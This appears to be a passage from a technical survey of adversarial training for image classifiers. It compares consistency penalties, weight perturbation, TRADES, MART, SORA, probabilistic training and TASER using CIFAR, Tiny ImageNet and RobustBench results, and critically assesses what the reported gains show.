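The method nearly removes robust overfitting for plain adversarial training and MART on the smaller network. The gains are smaller at the best checkpoint, at 1.4 to 2.8 points for these two methods and negligible for TRADES. TRADES did better without the penalty when Tack and colleagues switched on AutoAugment halfway through training. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.50%, compared with 47.68% with the penalty.

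These gains are much larger than the variation between random seeds. Over five seeds, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.71% for plain adversarial training and 48.87% for the full method, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.14. The full method combines augmentation with the penalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The choice of divergence matters more than the temperature. Varying $\tau$ between 0.5 and 5 changed PGD accuracy by only 0.8 points. When the consistency penalty was added to TRADES, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.68% to 43.25%, below the 46.32% of TRADES alone. Against 100-step PGD, the KL version still appeared to gain 2.8 points over TRADES. Its average confidence on clean images was only 0.37, compared with over 0.56 for the other versions, and Tack and colleagues suspect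 that this low confidence made it vulnerable.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Tack and colleagues also tested attacks outside the training limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Adding consistency regularisation to plain adversarial training raised accuracy against PGD at 16/255 from 19.23% to 23.47%. Against attacks limited only by a total change of 4000/255 across the image, it raised accuracy from 36.85% to 50.79% with plain adversarial training and from 29.58% to 48.32% with TRADES.

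These are large gains, but the baselines are overfitted final checkpoints trained without AutoAugment. Li and colleagues make a similar claim for their pseudo-label penalty. Testing either claim requires baselines with the same augmentation and stopping rule as the method being tested.

Tack and colleagues measured the effects of AutoAugment and the penalty separately for ordinary corruptions such as snow or blur. AutoAugment reduced the mean corruption error from 24.03% to 23.38%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 22.06%. The penalty therefore contributed about two thirds of the improvement, far more than its share against PGD.

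The second attack doubles the computation needed for each epoch. Halving the number of epochs offsets this and barely lowers final accuracy under AutoAttack, which was 48.57% after 200 epochs and 48.50% after 100.

### Stability in the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation adds no comparison between predictions. It asks that the loss on perturbed inputs stay low when the weights themselves change slightly:

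$$\min_\theta\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_{\theta+v}$ is the network with its weights shifted by $v$, and $\mathcal V$ limits the shift in proportion to the size of the weights. Each training step first perturbs a batch of images adversarially, then shifts the weights to raise the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original ones. This aims to reach a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect, in the hope that the network will also do better on new images.

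Tack and colleagues compared it with their own method on PreAct-ResNet-18. Each cell gives the final checkpoint's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 84.57 / 40.43 | 56.96 / 18.93 | 41.54 / 9.63 |
| With weight perturbation | 80.34 / 49.60 | 52.91 / 24.32 | 40.25 / 15.26 |
| With Tack and colleagues' method | 86.45 / 48.57 | 62.73 / 24.55 | 50.15 / 15.69 |

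Tack and colleagues' method is about as robust as weight perturbation, which leads by one point on CIFAR-10 and differs by at most 0.4 points on the other datasets. Their method is 6 to 10 points more accurate on clean images. When trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, it also had 41.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD, compared with 34.7% for weight perturbation. Stronger augmentation probably helps most when images are scarce, so the consistency penalty may explain only part of this gap.

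### One protocol for the main losses

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and published a leaderboard. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap, a measure of robust overfitting, is the difference between training and test accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Gap, points | Seconds per epoch |
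|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 25.0 | 30 |
| Plain, KL attack | 87.55% | 48.43% | 44.77% | 14.6 | 27 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 53.15% | 48.99% | 16.1 | 25 |
| MART | 82.26% | 53.84% | 46.94% | 17.4 | 22 |
| Squared error, clean labels | 81.47% | 53.34% | 49.05% | 15.3 | 36 |
| Squared error, perturbed labels | 73.98% | 54.08% | 48.41% | 8.4 | 36 |

The objectives in the last two rows add a squared distance between the clean and perturbed probabilities to a cross-entropy loss on either clean or perturbed inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call them clean and adversarial logit pairing, although their formulas compare probabilities rather than logits, and Kannan and colleagues' clean logit pairing used no attack.

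"Plain, KL attack" uses the TRADES attack, which raises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, but trains on the perturbed inputs with cross-entropy and the true label. Compared with ordinary PGD under the same training loss, the KL attack raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6. With the attack held the same, the TRADES loss was 4.2 points more robust than cross-entropy on perturbed inputs. The robustness of TRADES in this experiment therefore comes from its loss, and its attack, if anything, reduces robustness.

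Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude instead that the KL attack is more effective, based on a composite score that equally weights clean accuracy, several kinds of robustness, generalisation and training time. For someone who mainly cares about robustness to AutoAttack, the table supports the opposite conclusion.

TRADES and the squared-error version with clean labels differ by 0.06 points under AutoAttack, far too little to rank them. They use different attacks and distances, but both combine a clean label loss with a penalty on disagreement, and this shared structure seems to matter more than the choice of attack or distance. MART again has higher accuracy than TRADES under PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

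All the losses with a penalty have a smaller gap than plain adversarial training, but a smaller gap isn't always better. The squared-error version with perturbed labels has the smallest gap partly because it fits the training images less well. Its robust accuracy on them is only 62.5%, compared with 74.5% for plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the smaller gaps with a theorem that bounds the gap in terms of the largest disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions. If the penalty makes this disagreement small, the training objective can become smoother and the bound tighter. However, they define the disagreement as a maximum over all allowed weights as well as all perturbations, and training cannot lower that maximum because it selects only one set of weights. The theorem suggests a mechanism but does not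 show that this mechanism produced the gaps in the table.

Training time depends heavily on the implementation. TRADES took 17% less time per epoch than plain adversarial training here, whereas Waseda and colleagues measured 51% more. Differences of this size are not a good reason to choose one loss over another when both use the same number of attack steps.

### Differences between losses and between seeds

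*PRBench* gives one figure per method in this comparison, without a spread. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, using only crops and flips for augmentation. The table gives their Tiny ImageNet results, with the spread over the three runs for AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide, clean | Wide, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 46.32% | 17.07 ± 0.17% | 47.79% | 20.00 ± 0.16% |
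| TRADES | 46.75% | 16.60 ± 0.38% | 51.14% | 20.02 ± 0.38% |
| MART | 39.70% | 17.18 ± 0.16% | 45.57% | 21.07 ± 0.12% |
| Tack and colleagues | 46.54% | 17.60 ± 0.23% | 50.12% | 20.64 ± 0.22% |
| RAAT | 46.77% | 17.88 ± 0.12% | 49.32% | 21.30 ± 0.14% |

On each network, the five methods' accuracies under AutoAttack are within 1.3 points of one another. Several neighbouring pairs differ by less than the spread, including plain adversarial training and MART on ResNet-18, and plain adversarial training and TRADES on the wide network. The methods differ more in clean accuracy. On the wide network, TRADES is 3.4 points higher than plain adversarial training at the same robustness, while MART gains one point of robustness but loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy.

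The ranking also changes with the dataset. TRADES is the least robust of the five methods on Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18, but on CIFAR-10 it beats plain adversarial training by 0.9 points, which is more than the spread of either method (0.17 and 0.37). Also on CIFAR-10, MART differs from plain adversarial training by only 0.04 points, and TRADES differs from Tack and colleagues' method by 0.10.

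Every method used the same augmentation, so this comparison also independently tests the penalty on two perturbed views. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 point with ResNet-18 and lowered it by 0.1 points with the wide network. Both results are consistent with the penalty's small contribution in Tack and colleagues' ablation.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each penalty's weight separately. Wang and colleagues found the best robust accuracy at weights of about 6 to 8 for TRADES and MART, but 1 to 3 for RAAT and the method of Tack and colleagues. Using the same weight for all four would put one of these groups at a disadvantage.

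### SORA and the cost of the attack

*SORA* keeps the cross-entropy with the true label and reduces the computation needed for the attack by taking a single step. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few epochs while clean accuracy stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an example on CIFAR-10 with a wide network. Training on plain single-step attacks gave 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but 0.00% at 8/255, where clean accuracy was still 84.89%.

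The explanation in *SORA* is that the network learns to resist perturbations of exactly the size it trains on. One such network was highly accurate against single-step perturbations of some sizes and failed at others in between. SORA therefore varies the step size at random and adapts its upper limit to the shape of the loss:

$$x'=x+\eta+a\odot\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad a_j\sim U(0,\alpha^*),\qquad \alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big).$$

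Here $\eta$ is random noise of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel value, $g$ is the gradient at $x+\eta$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $v$ is a running average of $\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$, where $g'$ is the gradient at the perturbed input. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the ratio is 1. If the gradient has changed so much that $v=0$, the largest step is 0.02, or about 5/255. At $v=0.5$ it is about 10/255, and above $v=0.68$ it reaches the cap of 16/255. The weight update computes $g'$ anyway, so SORA needs almost no extra computation to use this information for the next batch.

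SORA clips the perturbed image only to valid pixel values, so a training perturbation can reach 24/255, three times the nominal limit of 8/255 that still applies in evaluation.

On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with SORA had 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, a single-step method that relies on stronger random noise, had 74.86% and 1.90%. On a hundred ImageNet classes, SORA had 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.38% and 15.52% for N-FGSM. SORA's adaptive rule varied the step size less on CIFAR-10, where it chose the largest step in all but a few early batches.

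Comparing $g$ with $g'$ also gives an early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine similarity between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap appeared between accuracy against PGD and single-step accuracy. Training with a consistency penalty could use the same check, because SORA changes how training finds $x'$ but doesn't restrict how the loss uses it.

### Robustness to random perturbations

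*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) aims instead to raise the probability that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation. In *PRBench*, even an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 97.64% of its correct predictions under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, although it had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Their method draws perturbed inputs with noisy gradient steps that raise the cross-entropy, while another term pulls the image back towards the clean one. It then minimises a weighted cross-entropy with the true labels:

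$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_i),y_i\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'_i),y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'_j),y_j)}}.$$

A stop-gradient keeps the weights $w_i$ constant during the update. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give less weight to inputs with a high loss to avoid concentrating on extreme cases.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, in the exact theory, the weighted gradient approaches the average gradient under Gaussian noise with enough samples per image. Full weighting would therefore turn the method into training on random noise, which offers almost no protection against an attacker. The practical version stays closer to adversarial training because $\beta$ is tiny. At their suggested value of 0.001, a loss of 3 gets only 0.25% less weight than a loss of 0.5.

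Weights this uniform seem unlikely to have the effect that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute to them. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, removing the weights lowered accuracy under the strongest noise from 67.12% to 63.98%. Variation between runs seems a more likely cause of this drop than a 0.25% change in weight, and repeated runs would show which it is.

The full method improves accuracy under noise, as intended, but is much less accurate against PGD. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 80.62% under the strongest noise, compared with 77.03% for plain adversarial training and 77.33% for TRADES. Against PGD, it reached 32.53%, compared with 45.80% and 48.78%. Where an attacker may choose the perturbation, the gain of 3.6 points over plain adversarial training under noise does not make up for the loss of 13.3 points under PGD.

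### Smoothness without perturbed inputs

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, do without an attack. They penalise the derivatives of the network at clean images, using information about where real images lie. Let $u(x)$ be a single output, by default the probability of the predicted class, and let $s(x)=\nabla\log p(x)$ be the score, the direction in which the density $p$ of the data rises fastest. The loss is

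$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\big(\Delta u(x)+s(x)^{\top}\nabla u(x)\big)^2.$$

The Laplacian $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of curvature. The other term measures how fast the output changes along the score. If real images lie near a surface in pixel space, the score points roughly towards that surface, so this term mainly limits how much the output changes when an image moves off the surface. A separate model estimates the score, which the classifier needs only during training.

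A simpler version, TASERLight, drops the Laplacian and penalises the variance of $s^{\top}\nabla u$ over the images. Suppose the score is $(3,0)$ and the gradient of the output is $(2,50)$. Their product is 6, and the 50 has no effect on it, but an attacker can still use the second direction, where the output is far more sensitive. The score differs from image to image, so training covers many directions, but for each image the first-order term constrains only one direction out of 3,072. Because the penalty is on the variance, it would be zero if the product were 6 on every image.

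Unlike *TASER*, TRADES needs an attack but no model of the data. Kozyra and Reinert present *TASER* mainly as a regulariser for distribution shift, and report gains there on spectroscopy, motion, heart-signal and image data. They state that their theory does not bound the model's error, so it offers no guarantee against PGD or AutoAttack.

### Model size and data on RobustBench

A model's rank on RobustBench depends on its network and training data as well as its loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis of the leaderboard had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best wide network in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a version of RAAT with MART's loss, had 52.10%.

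The choice of loss probably explains little of this difference. Across the six objectives in that comparison, accuracy on the wide network ranged from 50.83% to 52.10%. Replacing ResNet-18 with the wide network added 3.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the objective. RobustBench also includes much larger networks.

Extra images can have an even larger effect. In the earlier experiment, adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised the accuracy of TRADES against 20-step PGD by 7.7 points with the network unchanged. These effects were measured with different attacks and cannot simply be summed, but each is several times the range between the losses. A high RobustBench ranking is therefore weak evidence for the loss used, unless the same network trained on the same images with plain adversarial training does clearly worse.
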